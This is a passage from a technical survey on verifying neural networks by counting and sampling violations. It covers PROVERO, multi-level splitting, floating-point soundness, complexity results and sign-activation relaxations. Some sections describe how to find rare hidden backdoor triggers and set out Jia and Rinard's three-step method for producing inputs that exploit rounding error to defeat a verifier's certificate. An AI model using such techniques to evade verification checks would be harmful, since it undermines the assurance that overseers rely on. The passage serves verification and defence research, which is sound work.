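Counting also helps when there may be no violations at all. In the fairness results, the single-layer network predicts a higher income after a change from married to divorced for 0.00% of pairs. Because of rounding, this could mean zero or as many as 10¹⁴ of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs. If 10 billion random pairs contained no violation, one could conclude with 95% confidence that the density of violations is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which still allows up to about 700 million violating pairs. A solver that finishes its search can prove that there are none.

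Some regions are also hard to sample from. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a compressed network reports a clear road on the inputs where it disagrees with the original. If the disagreements are as rare as in the auditor's case, finding one takes about 10¹² draws. A counter can add the disagreement as extra clauses, count the inputs with and without the clear-road condition, and divide the first count by the second.

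### Testing a threshold

Within a year of NPAQ, the same group built PROVERO, which uses sampling. PROVERO checks whether the density is below a threshold θ instead of estimating the density itself, which can take far fewer samples when the density is far from θ. It needs only black-box access, the ability to run the network on chosen inputs, so the network can have any design.

Take θ = 0.1 with a margin η of 0.001 and a failure probability δ of 0.01. Plain estimation to that precision takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² draws by Baluta and colleagues' formula, or about 55 million. PROVERO starts with wide intervals on either side of the threshold and narrows them only if it has to:

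| Interval tested | Possible answer | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | yes, below the threshold | about 150 |
| 0.101 to 1 | no | about 40 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | yes | about 2,100 |
| 0.101 to 0.55 | no | about 100 |
| 0.075 to 0.1 | yes | about 10,300 |
| 0.101 to 0.326 | no | about 280 |
| … | | |
| 0.1 to 0.101 | yes or no | about 7.5 million |

Each test compares the observed share with a cut-off inside the interval. In an interval below the threshold, a share under the cut-off is strong evidence that the density is at most 0.1, and PROVERO answers yes. In an interval above it, a share over the cut-off leads to the answer no. Otherwise the program halves the interval and tries again. The number of draws for an interval from θ₁ to θ₂ is

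(√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ′)

where δ′ is δ divided by the largest possible number of tests. If the true density is 0.3, PROVERO needs only 4,246 draws, according to Baluta and colleagues.

PROVERO's guarantee has an additive margin, η. The program returns yes with probability at least 1 − δ if the density is at most θ, and no with probability at least 1 − δ if the density is above θ + η. In between, either answer is acceptable. A yes therefore shows only that the density is at most θ + η, which matters a lot when θ is small. In many of their experiments on digits, Baluta and colleagues set θ to 0.0001 and η to 0.001. The interval from 0 to θ is then narrower than the margin, so the program never tests it, and every yes comes from the last test. Such a yes means that the density is at most 0.0011, 11 times the threshold.

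### What PROVERO managed

The evaluation covers 33 networks that classify MNIST digits, with up to about 90,000 hidden units, and five that classify photographs from ImageNet, with 15 to 50 million. None is binarized, so NPAQ could not run on any of them. PROVERO gave a yes or no in more than 95% of the MNIST cases, with a limit of 600 seconds per image, and in more than 98% of the ImageNet cases, with a limit of 2,000 seconds.

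Baluta and colleagues compared their sampling method with ERAN, a verifier designed to prove that a region contains no violations. On the MNIST networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once pixels could shift by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it timed out on all five ImageNet networks. The comparison is a bit unfair to ERAN because proving that there are no violations is a much harder task.

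The correlation between adversarial hardness and the size of the change an attack needs averaged 0.86 for one standard attack and 0.84 for another, but for individual networks it fell as low as 0.39.

The evaluation reports a 687-fold saving in draws compared with plain estimation, at θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001. Most of that saving comes from the weakness of the baseline. The median case took 83,121 draws, which is exactly what the formula gives for running every test in the sequence, so in at least half of the cases the early tests saved nothing. A single fixed test would have needed only 10,600 draws, answering yes if at most four of the drawn inputs break the rule and no otherwise. Direct calculation shows that both of its error probabilities are below 1%.

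Later work supports this. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the series of intervals with one test that checks the evidence at regular points during sampling. The test accepts when an upper confidence bound on the density falls to θ, rejects when a lower bound rises above θ + η, and otherwise gives no verdict. The bounds must be wider than usual because repeatedly checking an ordinary 99% interval raises the chance of error above 1%. A baseline with an adaptive series of intervals, the same design as PROVERO's, needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws and gave a weaker guarantee.

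Li and colleagues used their test to check whether a compiler, which translates a network into faster code, had changed its predictions. This is similar to comparing a network before and after quantization. At a threshold of one in 1,000, the test accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected 4 and left 19 open. Such verdicts require more than a handful of draws. They point out that even when 1% of inputs are violations, 100 draws contain none 37% of the time.

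### Reaching rare failures

None of these tests can handle a density of 2⁻⁴⁰, because showing that the density is no larger than that takes at least a few times 2⁴⁰ draws. Rare-event methods can estimate densities this small by breaking one improbable event into a series of more likely ones. Webb and colleagues applied one such method, multi-level splitting, to neural networks. Physicists first used it in 1951 to study particles passing through a barrier.

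The method needs a score that measures how close an input comes to breaking the rule. For robustness, this is the lead of the best wrong class over the right one, so an input is violating when its score is at least 0. With Webb and colleagues' settings, the program works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Find the level that the best 10% reach. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
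3. Move each copy 1,000 times by a small random step, undoing any step that takes its score below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches 0, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

Estimating a density of 2⁻⁴⁰ takes twelve rounds in which 10% of the samples pass and a final round in which 91% pass. This requires about 120 million runs of the network, compared with 22 trillion for plain sampling.

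Webb and colleagues tested 500 properties of a small network that predicts car collisions. A formal verifier had already shown that 172 of them could fail. Splitting found a violation for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds. Plain random sampling took 3 minutes to draw 10 billion samples and missed the 8 rarest violations. The two methods agreed closely where plain sampling could give a reliable estimate.

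Splitting does not give a proven bound on the error. The estimate is correct on average only if the scores vary continuously and the copies in step 3 become fully independent draws from above the level. A limited number of random steps does not ensure that independence. The method also cannot show that there are no violations. When the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, the program stops and reports zero.

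Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, recovered part of the guarantee. Their program discards only the worst input in each round and certifies the network if it reaches a set number of rounds without finding a violation. If it keeps two inputs at a time, it needs 167 rounds to test for a density of 10⁻³⁰ with a 1% chance of wrongly certifying a network at that density. At 40 random steps per round, this takes fewer than 7,000 runs of the network. The 1% again assumes perfectly fresh replacements, so it holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps per round.

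Tit and colleagues tried the method on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, with the critical density set to 10⁻⁵⁰. The method certified all 107 cases that an exact verifier had proved safe, but also 9 of the 112 that the verifier had found unsafe. They attribute these 9 errors to setting the critical density too high. They may be right, but the random steps may also never have reached the violations, and the experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

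Methods that look inside the network can give a firmer guarantee than random sampling. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) divides the input region into parts that it can show to be safe or unsafe, and *BaB-prob* (2025) branches in a similar way. These methods are closer to counting than to sampling and, like counting, are hard to scale to large networks.

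Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which violations are common, then weights each input to correct the resulting bias. Choosing the distribution is difficult. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become unstable when the violating inputs lie in several separate clusters, since a program that has found one cluster may miss the others.

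Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated these probabilities for small language models, whose inputs are also discrete. Searching for inputs that produce a rare output and reweighting them worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both beat plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ and warns that a method based on internal values can be biased when those values do not follow a bell curve.

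Splitting is hard to apply to BNNs because their scores are discrete. If the last hidden layer has 20 neurons, the difference between two classes' scores can take at most 21 values, so thousands of inputs may tie. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) speeds up the search by following the network's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. But the sign activation in a BNN is flat everywhere except at its threshold, so it has no useful gradient.

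Splitting would probably fail on the auditor's hidden trigger. If a single neuron detects the 40 bits, it stays off when 39 of them are right, so the score is the same as when none are and can't guide the random steps toward the trigger. This part is easy for a solver with native neuron constraints, because once it assumes that the neuron is on, the constraint forces all 40 bits at once.

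## What does a finite input space allow that a continuous one does not?

Any network that runs on a computer has finitely many possible inputs, because the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Most verifiers nevertheless treat inputs as real numbers. A region of real numbers contains infinitely many points, so a network that breaks a rule somewhere in the region usually breaks it at infinitely many of them. Volume therefore replaces the count, and the violation density is the volume of the violating part divided by that of the whole region.

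### From counts to volumes

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x). ReLU, the most common activation in full-precision networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The output is the sum of the two neurons' values, which equals the distance between x and y. The rule is that the output must not exceed 1/2.

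When only the first neuron is on, the output is x − y, and the violating inputs form a triangle of area 1/8 in one corner of the unit square. When only the second is on, they form a triangle of the same size in the opposite corner, so the violation density is 1/4.

Every ReLU network divides up its inputs in this way. An activation pattern lists which neurons are on. Within one pattern the network is a linear function, so the violating inputs form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. The total violating volume is the sum of these polytopes' volumes. Two neurons have at most four patterns, but 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰, although many of these never occur.

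If x and y can only take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, the density is somewhat different:

| Bits per input | Possible inputs | Violating inputs | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 256 | 72 | 28.1% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 16,512 | 25.2% |
| continuous | infinitely many | infinitely many | 25% |

At 8 bits the volume is a good substitute for the count, but at one bit it is off by a factor of two.

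A count of 0 also proves that no input violates the rule, which a volume of 0 does not. If the rule were that the output must not be 0, the violating inputs would form the diagonal x = y. Their volume would be 0 because a line has no area, but 256 of the 8-bit inputs lie on it.

Volume also depends on the scale of the inputs. If a network fails whenever a light reading x is below 1/2, the density is 50%. If the sensor reports x² instead, the same failures occur below 1/4 and the density is 25%. A count doesn't change when someone relabels the inputs, but it still depends on which 256 levels the sensor's designer chose and on the choice to give each level equal weight.

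Weighting every input equally can be a very poor choice. Just over a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between 0 and 1, but fewer than 1% of them are 1/2 or more, because the format spaces numbers more finely near 0. If these numbers represent pixel brightness, counting each one once gives almost no weight to the brighter half of the scale. We can avoid choosing a measure on a finite input space only if we can justify equal weights.

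### Inputs that no device can receive

An 8-bit pixel takes one of the 256 values 0/255, 1/255, …, 255/255. Suppose a network errs only when a certain pixel lies between 0.5000 and 0.5005. The nearest values an 8-bit camera can produce are 127/255, about 0.4980, and 128/255, about 0.5020. A verifier that treats pixel values as continuous reports a violation. The violation is real for the real-valued function, but the network can never receive such an input from the camera, so a count over the possible pixel values correctly gives 0.

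Verifying a network over a continuous range instead of a grid of inputs can raise false alarms, because a failure may lie between grid points. It cannot give false assurance if the device computes the function that was verified, because a proof for every real value from 0 to 1 also covers the 256 values on the grid. Quantizing a network also changes the function, which is why Zhang and colleagues warn of both kinds of error.

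However, the discrete answer holds only for one device. A 10-bit camera can produce 512/1023, about 0.50049, which falls inside the gap. An 8-bit image can also contain values in the gap if software blurs it first. For example, averaging nine neighbouring pixels, four at 127/255 and five at 128/255, gives about 0.5002. An engineer should therefore count over the raw sensor values and include any preprocessing in the formula.

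Lazarus and Kochenderfer report what looks like this effect. They trained BNNs to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and checked one safety property. The version with 8-bit inputs satisfied it, but the versions with full-precision inputs did not. These networks were trained separately with different training losses, however, so the difference may have nothing to do with gaps between input values. Checking one trained network over both kinds of input would show whether the gaps matter.

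### Sums without rounding errors

Rounding errors can occur inside a network even when its input space is finite. A full-precision network that reads 8-bit pixels adds up thousands of floating-point products and rounds after each step. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so they can certify a network that behaves differently on a real machine.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such false certificates exist for ordinary trained networks. They used a verifier called MIPVerify, which treats verification as an optimization problem, and proceeded in three steps:

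1. Take an image that the verifier certifies as robust, and darken it until the verifier only just certifies it.
2. Ask the verifier for the permitted change that brings the network closest to an error.
3. Make tiny random changes to the resulting image, staying within the permitted region, until the running network misclassifies it.

They tried this on 32 MNIST images and 32 CIFAR images, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. Each of the five implementations failed at least once on each dataset.

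The certificates were false as stated, but these images are far from typical. The random changes were at most 0.0000002 per pixel at each step, while neighbouring 8-bit values differ by about 0.0039, nearly 20,000 times as much, so an 8-bit camera could not have produced the images. Rounding could also change the answer on an 8-bit image, but only if two scores were almost exactly tied, which is probably rare in a network that no one has tampered with.

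Verifiers that compute cautious bounds instead of exact answers have some accidental protection against false certificates. CROWN, one such verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard still obtained a false certificate from it by designing a network for that purpose.

The order of additions also affects the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ computed from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. Different chips and software libraries add in different orders, and some vary the order from run to run. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, conclude that bounding the exact result does not guarantee a bound on what a deployed network computes. None of the verifiers they tested was reliable for deployed networks. They mention fixed-point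 arithmetic, which amounts to integer arithmetic with a fixed scale, as a promising alternative.

Integer sums come out the same in any order if the device has enough bits to hold every running total. A signed 8-bit register that clips at 127 would compute 100 + 100 − 100 as 27, but 100 − 100 + 100 as 100. For a binarized neuron with 784 inputs and no bias, the running total stays between −784 and 784, so 11 bits are enough.

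Jia and Rinard point out that quantization can make results exact even on floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ then recovers the exact value, provided the hardware's error is always less than half of s₀s₁.

This advantage removes only one source of wrong answers, rounding error. Yang and colleagues note that verifiers for full-precision networks have repeatedly given incorrect results in the field's annual competitions. Their own BNN solver had no rounding errors, but it still had the bug that certificate checking exposed.

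### Why volumes are hard to compute

In 1988 Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved that computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard, even for a cube cut by a single plane. The inputs that turn on a single neuron with arbitrary weights form a region of this shape.

Approximating the volume is much easier for a single convex body. Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan announced a randomized algorithm in 1989 that estimates it to any chosen relative error in polynomial time. The algorithm starts from a small ball inside the body and enlarges it in stages, so that each shape fills a sizable fraction of the next. It estimates each fraction with a random walk and combines the fractions to get the total volume. This resembles multi-level splitting, but here the walk provably spreads through the body quickly, because a convex body has no narrow passages.

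The set of inputs on which a network violates a property is usually not convex. In the two-neuron example, it consists of two triangles in opposite corners, so a walk that moves in small steps inside one triangle never reaches the other. A program could list all the polytopes that make up the set, estimate each volume and add them up, but the list can be exponentially long. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes computing the exact volume as computationally prohibitive and gives random sampling as the usual substitute.

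No clever method can avoid this difficulty for every network, because a continuous network can imitate a Boolean formula. Let an input between 0 and 1/3 stand for the bit 0, and one between 2/3 and 1 for the bit 1. Two ReLU neurons make the conversion:

bit = 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

The property excludes inputs from the middle third. Alsmann and colleagues show that ReLU neurons can also compute the logic. An OR is the sum of its literals, capped at 1, and an AND of n clauses is ReLU(sum − (n − 1)).

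Each solution of a formula with n variables then becomes a small cube of volume 1/3ⁿ, so a formula with N solutions gives a total volume of N/3ⁿ. If we could compute this volume quickly, we could multiply it by 3ⁿ to count the solutions. Even a fast approximation with a bounded relative error would let us determine whether any solutions exist. The hardness results for BNNs therefore also apply to continuous inputs.

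### Halving a region without parities

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) extended counting to ordinary ReLU networks by placing a grid on the input space. Its exact method repeatedly calls a yes-or-no verifier to check whether a box contains a violating input and, if so, whether it also contains a safe one. If the box contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. At the end it adds up the boxes that contain only violating inputs.

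In their example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 must not give a negative output. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 101² = 10,201 points, and the network gives a negative output at 8,951 of them, or 87.7%.

In a continuous input space, a count of violations means little because it grows as the grid gets finer. For one aircraft network, Marzari and colleagues convert a violation rate of at least 2.35% into "at least 23547 violation points" at three decimal places. This is 2.35% of 1,001², the number of grid points for two inputs, but the network has five. The rate is more meaningful, and it approximates the fraction of the space's volume where the network violates the property.

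Random XOR constraints work only on bits, so the group's approximate method, CountingProVe, halves the box by sampling violating inputs, cutting at their median along one dimension, and keeping one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count, then scales that count up to estimate the total for the original box.

Each cut keeps a violating input with probability 1/2, as an XOR constraint does, so the estimate is correct on average. But a cut tends to keep or remove nearby inputs together, so the variance can be large. Marzari and colleagues rely on Markov's inequality, which uses only the average.

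Marzari and colleagues multiply each estimate by 2^(−0.02), or about 0.986, which gives only a weak guarantee that the result is too high with probability at most 98.6%. The method makes 350 estimates and takes the lowest as a lower bound on the rate. This bound is too high only if all 350 estimates are, which happens with probability at most 2^(−0.02 × 350), or about 0.8%. The proof doesn't limit how far below the true rate the lowest estimate may fall. Running the method on the safe inputs gives an upper bound. Marzari and colleagues claim at least 99% confidence for the interval, but each bound can fail with probability up to 0.8%, so the guaranteed confidence is only about 98.4%.

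| Network | Inputs | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | CountingProVe's interval | Time for interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
| Random network | 2 | 68.05% | 210 min | 66.21% to 69.1% | 45 min |
| Random network | 5 | unfinished | over 24 hours | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 min |
| Random network | 10 | unfinished | over 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
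| Aircraft network | 5 | unfinished | over 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

The random networks in the table have only two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Plain random sampling would do much better on all of these cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, fewer than 20,000 random inputs give an interval narrower than any in the table with 99% confidence, and this should take a fraction of a second. CountingProVe's guarantee is also only probabilistic, so the extra hours it takes have no clear benefit at these densities.

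### Bounds that hold with certainty

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) gives bounds on the violation rate that are certain to hold, rather than just likely to. It uses bound propagation, which takes a range for each input and computes a range that must contain the output.

In the two-neuron example, if x lies between 0.8 and 1 and y between 0 and 0.2, then x − y lies between 0.6 and 1. Every input in this box is violating, so the density is at least 0.04, the area of the box. If x and y both lie between 0 and 0.5, each neuron's output is between 0 and 0.5, so simple interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0 and 1, which is inconclusive. The true maximum is 0.5, but the calculation gives a looser bound because it doesn't account for the two neurons never being on at once.

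The program splits inconclusive boxes and tries again, starting with the most probable ones. At any moment, the violation rate is at least the total probability of the boxes it has proved violating, and at most 1 minus the total probability of the boxes it has proved safe.

Boetius and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The property requires that the advice "clear of conflict" not get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They compared their bounds with exact rates that Marzari's group had computed on more powerful hardware.

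| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

These are useful results for a desktop computer without a graphics chip. But for the rarest violations, the upper bound is still more than three times the lower bound after an hour. Sampling would estimate all three rates more closely in seconds, but without certainty.

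The method also works on discrete inputs. Each split leaves fewer values in a box, so the program eventually reaches boxes that contain a single input, which it can check by running the network. On continuous inputs, the bounds converge but may never meet, and the proof of convergence requires the assumption that an input has probability 0 of landing exactly on the boundary between safe and violating.

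Boetius and colleagues tested discrete inputs on census data to see whether a network's favourable predictions were balanced enough between the sexes. With up to seven attributes, their program answered in under 30 minutes. With eight, which have 2.4 billion combinations, it exceeded the one-hour limit. It was faster than their program for checking every combination when there were more than three attributes, but a better exhaustive check might well be faster still. The network has only ten hidden neurons, and Webb and colleagues ran a larger one on 4 million inputs a second. At that speed, 2.4 billion runs take ten minutes.

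Splitting boxes works poorly with hundreds of inputs, because cutting each of 784 pixels once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the best yes-or-no verifiers can instead split on whether a neuron is on or off, then bound many cases at once on a graphics chip. Each case restricts the inputs to a more complicated shape than a box. This hardly matters when the verifier only has to prove that the shape contains no violation, but measuring the shape's volume takes a lot of computation. Boetius and colleagues name this as the obstacle to using neuron splits in their method.

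### Finiteness does not lower the worst case

Solutions are often easier to find among real numbers than among whole numbers. Finding real numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which is called linear programming, takes polynomial time. The problem becomes NP-hard if the solution must consist of whole numbers, as in integer programming.

Whether a neuron with weights 6, 10 and 15 can have a weighted sum of 14 depends on which inputs are allowed. If they can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, the values 1, 0.8 and 0 work, but if they must be bits, the only possible sums are 0, 6, 10, 15, 16, 21, 25 and 31. Three bits have only eight combinations to check, but no known method is always fast for hundreds of bits and very large weights. A binarized neuron avoids this problem because only the number of true literals matters, though the difficulty returns when a network combines many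 neurons.

Deciding whether a whole network fails on any input is NP-complete for both continuous and discrete inputs. Alsmann and colleagues prove membership in NP differently for each. For a network with exact rational numbers, they guess the activation pattern, which makes the network linear, and then use linear programming to search for a failing input. For a quantized network, they guess the failing input and run the network on it. Both guesses are short and quick to check. But once a verifier has fixed the activation pattern, the remaining problem is a linear program, which is easy to solve, if the inputs are continuous, and an integer program, which can be hard, if they are discrete.

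The number of inputs matters more when each input can take only finitely many values. A network with one 8-bit input has only 256 cases to check. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verification is still NP-hard for a network with a single continuous input, by reduction from networks with many Boolean inputs. A real number can have any number of digits, so one continuous input can encode all the Boolean inputs.

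Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which seems to make them harder to verify than real-valued ones. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. Alsmann and colleagues write that there is "some widespread misunderstanding" about this result. It is only a lower bound, and it concerns properties written in bit-vector logic, which can refer to single bits and describe non-convex sets of inputs. Most verification work uses linear inequalities instead.

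The result also depends on how the problem specifies the bit width. In one version, the network is already quantized and stores its weights at the width it uses. In the other, the network has exact rational weights, and a separate number gives the width at which to evaluate it.

| Network | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational numbers | NP-complete | not considered |
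| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Evaluated at a given fixed-point width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Evaluated at a given floating-point width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

Giving the width as a separate number matters because a short number can specify an enormous width. A width of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write, but each input value then has a million bits. A failing input may be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, so guessing and checking it can take more than polynomial time. NEXPTIME, the class in the last row, allows guesses of exponential length.

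For fixed-point numbers, Alsmann and colleagues' algorithm needs only polynomial memory because it reads all values one bit at a time, starting with the last. It stores only the position and some running information about each neuron, such as the carry. Floating-point numbers must first be aligned by their exponents, which can require storing a very long stretch of bits. If the exponent has a fixed number of bits, this stretch is bounded and the problem is again PSPACE-complete.

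Alsmann and colleagues' results show that the jump from NP to PSPACE requires both a richer property language and a separately stated width, since checking bit-vector properties of already quantized networks is still NP-complete. They attribute the jump to the richer language, not to quantization. The PSPACE result does not apply to a finished 8-bit network.

### Why relaxations fit a sign activation poorly

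Worst-case complexity doesn't explain why verifiers for continuous networks handle much larger models in practice. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes rapid recent progress in scaling these verifiers, particularly those based on CROWN, even though the problem is NP-hard. Yang and colleagues say earlier methods based on SAT solvers and counters were limited to "toy-sized BNNs with hundreds of neurons and a few layers".

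Much of the difference comes from convex relaxation, which replaces each activation with a simple convex region that contains its graph, so the verifier can work with linear inequalities. Any property it proves for the relaxed network also holds for the real one. If the proof fails, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, where the relaxation is tighter.

Splitting the inputs works well for ReLU because the function is continuous. The tightest convex region around its graph is a triangle at most 0.5 high when a neuron's sum lies between -1 and 1, and at most 0.005 high when the sum lies between -0.01 and 0.01, so splitting the inputs steadily tightens the bounds.

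The sign activation jumps from -1 to +1 at its threshold. The programs that Lazarus and Kochenderfer used describe this with a variable β that must be 0 or 1:

lβ ≤ t ≤ u(1 − β) and output = 1 − 2β

Here t is the neuron's sum, and l and u are its lowest and highest possible values. The relaxation lets β take any value from 0 to 1. At t = 0 both inequalities then hold for every β, so the output can be anything from -1 to +1. Narrowing the range of t to ±0.01 doesn't help, because the output can still span that whole interval until the verifier can show that t stays on one side of the threshold.

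This relaxation can be useless over the whole input space. If each input can take any value from -1 to +1 and the first-layer neurons have no bias, setting every input to 0 makes every sum in that layer 0. The relaxed network then lets those neurons pass any values to the next layer.

The relaxation is only slightly better on small regions. Flipping one input changes a binarized neuron's sum by 2, so flipping up to five changes it by at most 10. If a neuron has 100 inputs and a threshold of 0, and the terms of its sum behave like coin tosses, the sum typically lies about 10 from the threshold. About two thirds of such neurons could then change their output within a Hamming ball of radius 5, and the relaxation is loose for every neuron that can.

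Kim and Luedtke's layer-by-layer search for neurons that can't flip recovers some of the lost precision, but only for the yes-or-no question.

Lazarus and Kochenderfer suggest that faster verification may justify the difficulty of training BNNs. However, they certified fewer test images for the BNN than for the full-precision network. The figures were 88.2% and 94.3% with pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 61.8% and 80.7% with changes of up to 0.3.
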